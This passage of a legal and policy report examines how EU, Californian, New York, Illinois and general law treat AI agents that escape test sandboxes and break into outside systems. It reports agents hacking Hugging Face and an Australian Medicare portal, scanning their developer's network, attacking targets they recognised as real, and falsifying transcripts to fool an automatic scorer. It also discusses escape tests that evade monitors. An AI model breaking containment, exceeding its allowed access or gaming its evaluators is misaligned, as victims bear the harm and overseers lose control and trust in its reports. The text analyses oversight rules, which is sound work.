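2. It checks what caused the incident. The definition in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, concerns an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", whereas Article 55 regulates models. An agent with tools and a harness is probably a system, so this mismatch shouldn't decide the case.

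3. It looks for one of the harms in the definition. There has been no death or serious harm to health, and no serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious harm to property is doubtful. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that draft Commission guidance considers the importance of the damaged property and the permanence of the damage, and the Lyon company still has its database. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is written for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, so it is only an indirect guide here.

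4. That leaves a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the model has copied personal data without permission. This is the developer's clearest reason to report. Had the model copied only source code, none of the four harms would clearly fit, however serious the break-in.

5. It works out the deadline. The Code allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights. The copied data would put the incident in the 15-day group, but the break-in itself belongs in the five-day group. A careful signatory would report within five days.

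The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's list of harms doesn't include them, so the Act may not require anyone to report them. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the deadline never started, though this may not matter for one that wants to stay on good terms with the AI Office.

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, so an undetected break-in has no deadline. If the Lyon company's data went missing in April and the developer first read the transcript in July, a report five days later would be on time. After the initial report, the signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, but the procedure does not require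 the signatory to send them to the Lyon company.

OpenAI seems to have met the five-day deadline. It matched the stolen credentials on 20 July, and EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that the Commission had confirmed receiving its notification by 23 July. Anthropic had identified its break-ins by 24 July. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them before going public. Anthropic went public on 30 July, so it could have met or just missed a five-day deadline of 29 July. Neither article establishes whether these first contacts were formal reports under Article 55.

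*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI's practice since then shows that the reporting threshold is unsettled. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious-incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis finds it hard to match that event to any of the four harms. He suggests that a narrow reading would have looked bad just after OpenAI had promised to disclose more.

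OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The article acknowledges that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, although its headline presents this as a failure to follow the rules.

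The Commission has published a template for reporting incidents with these models and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A report may still give the Commission reason to investigate, which is presumably why some companies would rather keep the reporting threshold high.

### Enforcement since August 2026

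The duties on these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, days after the summer's disclosures. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Most of the models in the July break-ins are too new to qualify for the later deadline.

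Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (RiskTemplate, 2026), for an intentional or negligent breach. The fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover mentioned in The Indian Express apply to other parts of the Act. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum under Article 101 would be $600 million, probably far more than the cost of checking a sandbox. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or require the provider to withdraw it.

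So far the AI Office has mainly requested information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, the day Virkkunen confirmed them. Mätzler's date is more likely to be the day the Office sent them, since his firm represents providers and saw the process firsthand.

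One set of requests went to developers of highly advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. Arab48 says the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security, which appears to merge the two sets.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, Article 91 gives the power to request documents and other information needed to show compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

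On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, that the security questions in the requests included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The panel met that day in special session to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. The question suggests that the AI Office sees containment as part of its job, however lawyers interpret Article 2(8). It doesn't settle the law, because a regulator may ask about something it later finds it can't punish.

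Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests about the summer's break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. These requests may be the August requests, since Virkkunen described their subjects in nearly the same words. When Hardwareluxx reported on the requests, the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty.

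A finding would also be difficult because the break-ins happened in July, before the Commission's powers began, and it isn't obvious that the Commission could fine a company for them. The September incidents wouldn't have this timing problem, but they would raise the pre-market question, at least where the model was still in training.

AP reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people for this work when enforcement began. The Office can interview company staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The channel could be particularly useful for test environments, because an engineer who knows that a supposedly offline sandbox is online can tell the Office before anyone outside the company notices. According to Mätzler, the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

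The Commission may soon have to contain models during tests of its own. EFE reported that in July it was negotiating with Anthropic over how to test Mythos without endangering essential EU infrastructure or letting the company obtain sensitive information. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already had access. Article 92 lets the Commission bring in independent experts for its evaluations but sets no standard for the environment they use.

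## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois clearly apply to models before release, because a developer has duties under them once it starts training a large enough model. But none of them sets a standard for isolating a test. They mostly require a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. An agent's break-in at an outside company will often not count as a serious incident.

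The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. Much of its wording reappears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws form a de facto national standard because the leading developers will operate in those states as well as nationwide.

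All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
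| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones |
| What they publish | A safety framework (large developers) and a report with each new model | The same, but the framework must go into detail | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
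| Summaries of internal-use risk (large developers) | To the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | Report within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one occurred |
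| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | The same | The same |
| Who audits | Nobody | Nobody | An independent third party, every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The penalties in the last row apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but doesn't face these fines if it fails to. A testing firm such as Irregular has no duties under any of the three laws, even if the test runs on its machines, unless it trains a frontier model itself.

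### The clauses that touch containment

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from "internal use" of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This is the closest any of the laws comes to a containment rule. An agent that uses a flaw in a package store to reach the internet has gotten around its developer's oversight, so a developer that runs its own cyber tests would struggle to write this part of the framework without considering its sandboxes.

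But the clause covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. A developer could reasonably conclude that a routine cyber test doesn't pose a risk on that scale and leave the test out of the framework.

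The laws apply less clearly to tests by outside evaluators. Under all three, giving a third party a model mainly for evaluation is not deployment, and a test on Irregular's machines is hard to describe as Anthropic's internal use. The framework must still cover catastrophic risk in general and the use of third parties to assess it, but the part about models getting around oversight may not apply to these tests, which were the kind that went wrong most often in 2026.

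The laws also require frameworks to cover the security of unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Counting the model itself as an "internal" party seems a stretch, and even then the clause would only cover the model copying its weights out.

The laws also don't specify how good a framework has to be. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and a paragraph of generalities might be enough. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which gives the state more grounds to reject a vague answer. Both laws copy a problem from the companies' own frameworks, because they refer to mitigations "based on the results of assessments", which would come after the tests.

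Frameworks must also explain how the developer incorporates national standards and industry best practices. A developer that ignored the federal practices of October 2026 might struggle to explain this, though it could argue that voluntary guidance isn't a standard.

The laws make it possible to fine a large developer for not following its own framework. Anthropic's promise to check its sandboxes before every cyber test is in a post on its website. If Anthropic moved the promise into its framework under SB 53, it could be fined up to $1 million for a missed check. This gives companies a reason to leave their most specific containment promises out of their frameworks, even though legislators would want them included.

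A promise in a blog post may still have some legal effect. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to check its sandboxes when it knew it didn't could break this rule. The laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company would not break the rule by saying its tests were offline if it honestly and reasonably believed they were.

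A state could learn about weak containment from the regular summaries of internal-use risk before anything goes wrong. But a developer only has to send a summary of "any assessment" it has made, so the state learns about test environments only if the developer chose to assess them.

The fines are also small for companies of this size and far below the EU's maximum. It is unclear whether a hundred test runs without a promised check would count as one violation or a hundred.

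### SB 53's definition of an incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The earlier Lyon example helps show how they apply. An unreleased model under test used an open connection to copy a software company's customer data, but nobody was hurt.

**Weights.** The first kind is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, "that results in death or bodily injury". The Lyon break-in doesn't qualify because the model took someone else's customer data, not its own weights. Even if it had copied its weights to a server in Lyon, the developer would not have to report this under this first kind unless someone was physically hurt.

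**Catastrophic harm.** The second is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The model carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, so its conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk. But on the natural reading, such a risk has materialised only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. Property includes intangible property, so data could count, but the loss of a few hundred customer records would fall far short of $1 billion.

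Under a looser reading, it would be enough for the attack to have created a real risk of damage on that scale and done some harm. The Lyon case would probably fail this test too. The Hugging Face attack is harder to judge, since many other organisations use the models that company hosts, and an attacker with administrator access might have tampered with them. SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which supports the looser reading a little, but the word "materialization" still supports the stricter one.

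**Loss of control.** The third is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". SB 53 doesn't define loss of control. If a model was told to hack and then hacked the wrong company through an open connection, its developer could argue that it was misdirected rather than out of control. That argument would be much weaker if the model had recognised the company as real and carried on. It doesn't matter in the Lyon case, because nobody was injured.

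If the agent had broken into a hospital and delayed one patient's treatment, the developer would have to decide whether it had lost control of the model and whether the delay had injured the patient. A single injury is enough here, because the 50-person threshold does not apply.

**Deception.** The last kind requires no injury, so it is the most likely to cover a break-in like this one. It applies when a model does all of the following:

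- uses deceptive techniques against its developer
- does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring
- does so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior"
- shows materially increased catastrophic risk in the process.

The Lyon model's break-in doesn't meet the definition, because the model used an open connection and deceived nobody at the developer. Deceiving an outsider wouldn't be enough either, because the definition refers to the controls and monitoring "of its frontier developer". The AISI agent with fake accounts targeted people on GitHub, and it was working under AISI's controls. A model that deceived the monitors at a private testing firm would fall outside the definition for the same reason.

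Deception that happens to occur during a capture-the-flag test should still count, despite the exception for evaluations. "This behavior" seems to mean deceiving the developer to get round its controls, while a capture-the-flag test is designed to elicit hacking. A developer might reply that a test with reduced safeguards is meant to elicit hostile behaviour of every kind, but this would stretch the exception to cover most dangerous-capability tests.

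The exception fits much better when the task is to escape from a sandbox without alerting the monitors. Anthropic now wants its partners to have models attempt escapes, and OpenAI runs similar exercises. If a model in such a test tricked its monitors and actually escaped, the developer could argue that it had asked for this behaviour. One could answer that the model left "the context of an evaluation" when it reached a real company. The text is unclear on this point, but the developer's reading would have the odd result that developers need not report the tests most likely to end in an escape.

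Of the 2026 incidents, the Hugging Face attack comes closest to meeting the deception limb. OpenAI ran the environment itself, and its agents got past the company's controls and sometimes falsified their transcripts. But exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deceptive, and most of the falsifications targeted the automatic scorer, which may not count as control or monitoring. OpenAI would also have had to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A cautious company would probably have reported the attack, but its lawyers could have made a reasonable case against doing so.

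If the incident was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, when it matched the stolen credentials, the 15-day reporting period ended on 4 August. The period could also be counted from the later date when somebody first noticed the deception, because the deception is what would have made the break-in a critical safety incident.

The Lyon developer therefore probably doesn't have to report the event to California. The same event would almost certainly be a control incident under the federal guidance of October 2026, and a careful signatory of the EU's Code would report it within five days. The difference may be partly because the California Legislature was thinking of released products. In its findings, it mentions hacking and loss of control as possible dangers but describes incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts".

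### The same break-in under the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act lists the same four kinds of incident in the same words. The Lyon break-in doesn't qualify under the weights or loss-of-control categories because nobody was hurt, and it doesn't qualify as catastrophic harm because the loss was too small. It doesn't qualify under the deception category because the model didn't deceive its developer. Whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies is uncertain here too, but the looser reading of catastrophic harm has less support in New York because the RAISE Act's operative sections contain no instruction to interpret them liberally.

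The act may also not cover some tests, because it applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A model that a company developed in San Francisco and tested on servers in Tel Aviv might fall outside the act until release. If a few of the company's engineers worked on the model from New York, the state could argue that the company partly developed it there. It is unclear whether an agent "operates" in New York when it breaks into a server there while the model runs elsewhere.

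New York's deadline would matter more than its definition of an incident. A developer must report within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait for a full investigation. If the act had been in force in July and OpenAI's discovery on 20 July had met that standard, the deadline would have been 23 July. Illinois has the same deadline and four-part definition, so the Lyon developer would probably have no duty to report there either.

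The act expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. A developer might use this to blame an evaluator that left a connection open, but the developer would still have the duty to report.

New York also has the best means of filling the gap. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. The office may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could perhaps ask developers to report every test in which an agent reached an outside system, whether or not anyone was hurt. If a developer objected that this changes the definition of an incident, the office could present it as a separate report, which the act seems to allow.

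The states could also change these laws by revising their definitions. California's Department of Technology must review some of SB 53's definitions by January 2027. The definitions listed for review determine which models and developers the law covers, and they don't include the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's office will recommend updates to the state's act in annual reports from January 2028, and the Illinois agency will do the same from 2029.

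### Illinois's annual audit

SB 315 requires every large developer to hire an independent third party each year, starting in 2028, to audit its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no comparable requirement. New York considered third-party audits but left them out of its final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

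The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

An auditor could probably examine the records of a test environment. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, which could include network settings, logs and the results of isolation checks. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. It is less clear that "materials" would include a live sandbox, where an auditor could try to reach an outside address. Access to an evaluator's machines may be even harder to get, because a developer can't let an auditor into another company's network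 unless its contract with that company allows it.

The larger problem is that the auditor would check the environment mostly against the developer's own promises, because an SB 315 audit tests compliance with the law's section on frameworks and transparency. The law requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but these govern how the auditor works.

A framework might promise that the developer will verify that every high-risk cyber test is offline before it starts. If the auditor reviewed the records of 400 tests and found no check for 12 of them, that could be a material deviation. The report would have to describe and explain it, and the attorney general could seek a fine. If the framework promised only "appropriate security during testing", the auditor would have to decide what was appropriate without a standard. A framework with no rule on containing tests, such as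 Anthropic's current one, would give the auditor even less basis for finding a deviation.

The report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. A determined auditor could use that assessment to criticise a badly run test environment, even if the framework was vague. But the criticism would be an opinion, and the state could not fine the developer just for disagreeing with it.

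SB 315 puts incident reporting in a different section from the one the audit covers, so an auditor might not have to check whether the developer reported its incidents. However, the framework does have to explain how the developer identifies and responds to them.

### California's verifiers and registered auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment of AI. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models, according to a press release from the California State Senate. The Government Operations Agency will direct the framework, which takes effect in January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, Ramos reports.

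Accounts differ on what the verifiers will judge. CIO Dive says they will assess whether systems comply with state law. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly, written before the bill's final passage, called them "effectively super-auditors" that could judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. State law has no isolation standard, so a verifier that only checked compliance would, like an auditor in Illinois, have no such standard to apply. A verifier that looked beyond the minimum could ask whether a developer checks its sandboxes, limits network access and monitors its tests live, perhaps using the federal practices as criteria.

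A developer that wanted such an assessment could give the verifier access to its test environments. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer with a badly run environment could choose not to request an assessment.

AB 1405 sets standards for auditors. CIO Dive describes them as covering independence, transparency and integrity, which would help a buyer avoid an auditor with a conflict of interest but not judge a sandbox. The law could complement Illinois's, because Illinois requires an audit and California will have a list of auditors. According to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), the two California laws set "first-in-the-nation standards" for this work. That makes sense for standards, but Illinois had already made audits compulsory in July.

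### Filings and enforcement

California's Office of Emergency Services has a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Members of the public can also use it, so a company that found a developer's agent in its servers could report the break-in. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

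Both kinds of filing are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't use it to find out whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported the July break-ins. Starting in January 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If the companies decided that the break-ins didn't meet the definition, these reports might not mention them.

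Enforcement is mainly up to each state's attorney general. An attorney general investigating a test environment would probably find it easier to prove that a developer broke a specific promise in its framework than that it failed to report an incident, because so much of the definition of an incident is open to argument.

Employees may be the best source of evidence. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a substantial danger to the public to the attorney general. An engineer could use this protection to report an open connection if the developer had promised isolation in its framework. Without such a promise, the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the sandbox posed a catastrophic risk. Neither law's list of protected disclosures includes telling a company that an agent had entered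 its server. New York dropped its whistleblower provisions from the final act.

California's whistleblower provisions have their own definition of a critical safety incident. Under this definition, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, theft of model weights counts even if it causes only property damage. The definition helps determine which employees are protected but doesn't change what a developer has to report.

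### Federal law

Federal law can override the three state laws. SB 53 states that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A national law that displaced all three would take away the states' power to fine a developer for breaking its own containment promises, unless Congress put something similar in place. It would not remove any isolation standard, because the state laws don't set one.

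The governors and legislators behind these laws present them as a response to federal inaction. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said when he signed SB 315 that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to Capitol News Illinois.

The three laws also let developers follow federal rules in place of state ones. A state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer that chooses this option violates state law if it fails to meet the federal document's standards. In Illinois, the federal document must also require equivalent independent audits.

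This could turn federal guidance into a binding rule. If California designated the federal practices of October 2026 and a developer opted in, the much broader federal definition of a control incident might apply, and the Lyon break-in would then be reportable. This probably won't happen with the current practices. They make reporting to government voluntary, so California would struggle to call them equivalent to a duty to report within 15 days, and a developer would have little reason to choose the broader definition. A later version with mandatory reports and a deadline would have a better chance, and a company might accept it to avoid dealing with several states separately.

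## Duties to outsiders when a test reaches their systems

The EU and state rules on incidents mainly create duties to governments. They don't appear to give a company any right to a warning or compensation when an AI agent breaks into its systems. The company has to rely on general law on computer crime, negligence, data breaches and consumer protection, much of which assumes a human intruder.

### The Medicare case

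The best documented case involves Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI had an unreleased model research public spending on medicine, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a chronology based on government documents, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregated figures. (It was already 19 June in Australia, so accounts give both dates.)

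After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or credentials.

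OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The company took another 30 days to notify anyone. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that it attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early in September, but the government received no formal notice until about a week later. At 2.42am Australian time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.

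The government caused some of the later delay. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, informed ASD and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

The breach happened during a test. OpenAI told ITPro that its models had been looking for answers "during an internal evaluation", and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports the same explanation. Some accounts mention training, probably because OpenAI's review also covered training runs. The test involved looking up statistics, so rules written for cyber tests, such as ASD's guidance and Anthropic's August practices, probably would not have covered it. An offline check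 would not have helped, because the task needed the internet. OpenAI would have had to monitor the run live or restrict what the agent could send to websites.

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

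Kwon said that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. OpenAI now notifies organisations before it fully understands what happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours.

### Why computer-crime law fits poorly

Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to get access that one knows is unauthorised. Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data likewise requires intent and knowledge. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information.

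A prosecutor in the Medicare case would first need a defendant. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, calls AI agents "a poor fit" for these offences because an agent isn't a legal person and can't hold intent or knowledge. The defendant would therefore have to be OpenAI or its staff. The prosecutor could probably prove the physical part of the offence against them, because they started the run that made the portal's server release files.

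Intent is harder to prove. OpenAI's staff wanted the agent to collect statistics, perhaps from this portal, but nothing suggests they wanted it to access anything beyond the public pages. The prosecutor could argue that anyone who sends out an agent intends whatever access it obtains, but that would make nearly every accident a crime. The argument is slightly stronger for cyber tests in Britain, where the intent need not concern a particular computer. A tester who tells an agent to break into a computer does intend a break-in, though only into one the tester is entitled to attack.

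Establishing what the developer knew is even harder. OpenAI learned of the access almost eight weeks after it happened. In Anthropic's cases, the company thought its tests were offline, so it didn't know its models could reach outsiders.

Courts normally look for a company's knowledge in its people and its culture. A prosecutor might argue that the agent's written reasoning also counts, since Claude Opus 4.7 noted that its target was real, but it would be a big step to include the output of a program. Such reasoning also wouldn't always help the prosecutor, since in an account quoted by Willison, a model attacked a real website after "mistaking it to be part of the simulated environment".

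Offences based on recklessness don't solve the problem. The US offence of recklessly damaging a computer still requires intentional access, and the British one requires the defendant to know that the act is unauthorised.

The prosecution would have a stronger case if staff saw an agent breaking into outside systems and let it continue. On 27 June, OpenAI staff let a test continue after seeing agents misbehave, but the agents were scanning OpenAI's own network at the time.

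No court has tested any of this in the Medicare case. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but it also reports that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they had not determined whether there was one. A breached organisation that wants an investigation should therefore make a formal report, as Hugging Face did in July.

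Australia may create an offence that would not require prosecutors to show that anyone at the company wanted or expected the break-in. The government's review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that ...", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). British law already has an offence of this type for bribery.

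### What a negligence claim would have to prove

Negligence fits better because it depends on how carefully the tester acted. The claimant must prove that the tester owed it a duty of care, that the tester failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss the law compensates. The details vary between the US, the UK and Australia, but a claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI shows the main difficulties.

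Hugging Face was not a party to the test, but a duty of care doesn't require a contract. Hugging Face would argue that a company running agents built to attack software could foresee that they might attack someone else's software. That is very hard to deny after the summer of 2026, but less obvious for the Medicare test in June, when OpenAI had set a harmless research task and had not yet found the later incidents.

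**Breach of duty** is the strongest part of the claim. OpenAI knew on 27 June that agents were acting outside their task, and on 4 July that they had taken over the package store. It resumed cyber tests three days later. Hugging Face could argue that a careful tester would have added a second barrier or waited. The US practices came out in October, so they couldn't directly set the standard for July, but a later claimant could use them as a benchmark. In the Irregular cases, the claimant could point out that nobody took the simple precaution of checking the connection.

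**Causation.** OpenAI could not convincingly argue that the agents' own decisions caused the harm. A burglar's decision can relieve the person who left a gate open of liability, but an agent is not a legally responsible person, and containment is meant to prevent its escape. OpenAI could more plausibly point to weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, for which a court might reduce the damages. Kwon's advice that Australian organisations should invest more in website safeguards resembles this defence, although he didn't offer it as one.

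**Loss.** Many claims would probably fail because courts in all three countries are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from an injury or damage to property. After a break-in, the victim mostly pays for staff time, outside investigators and rebuilding servers. Hugging Face could try to argue that unusable machines or altered data are property damage, but copying a code repository leaves the original intact. Services Australia lost even less, because the agent took no personal data and the agency was already considering retiring the portal by mid-September.

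The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of responding to a break-in. But the claimant would have to prove intentional access, and the act bars claims for the negligent design of software. A statute that made careless testers pay victims' response costs would close this gap without creating a new crime.

The claimant would also need evidence, and the developer holds the best evidence. OpenAI offered Services Australia supporting evidence, but a company in a dispute with a developer might need a court order to get an agent's transcript. The company's own logs may no longer exist by the time it learns it has a claim.

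### Data-breach and consumer-protection law

Data-breach laws generally require the organisation that held the personal data to give notice of a breach. If a test agent copies a company's customer records, the company may therefore have to report to its regulator and warn its customers, which it can do only after learning of the breach, even though someone else caused it.

The Medicare agent took no personal data, and a briefing for ministers stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that Australia may change its privacy laws to make AI companies report breaches they are responsible for. Experts interviewed for the article think any reporting duty could mirror new Australian laws that require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours.

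Consumer-protection law doesn't require intent either. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has applied this standard to careless data security and could try to apply it to careless testing, though it would have to show injury to consumers and not only to a software company. A false claim that tests were isolated might be easier to pursue as deception. Victims can't sue under the FTC's statute themselves.

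### How long the victims waited

The delays in the TechRadar article on victims measure different things. OpenAI's 84 days run from the breach to the notice, Anthropic's 72 from the act to its discovery, and Google's four months or so from the breach to public confirmation. Separating the stages gives a fairer comparison:

| Case | From the event to the developer's discovery | From discovery to notice |
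|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 54 days | 30 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9 days from the first intrusion | Same day, though Hugging Face had already detected the attack |
| Anthropic: three organisations | About three months for the earliest | 3 to 4 days before it began contacting them |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | Not known |
| Google: three companies | About two months, if it learned from Irregular in late July | Not known; public confirmation came about seven weeks later |

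Anthropic responded much faster than OpenAI once it knew about a break-in, but neither company was good at noticing break-ins. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company would now notify authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

If OpenAI had been subject to a 72-hour deadline from discovery, Services Australia would have heard by about 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

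### Investigations and planned laws

**United States.** An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the attack can't have been the original reason for it. The confirmation seems to be the latest public step, and the FTC has not announced any findings that would show whether the investigation covers containment.

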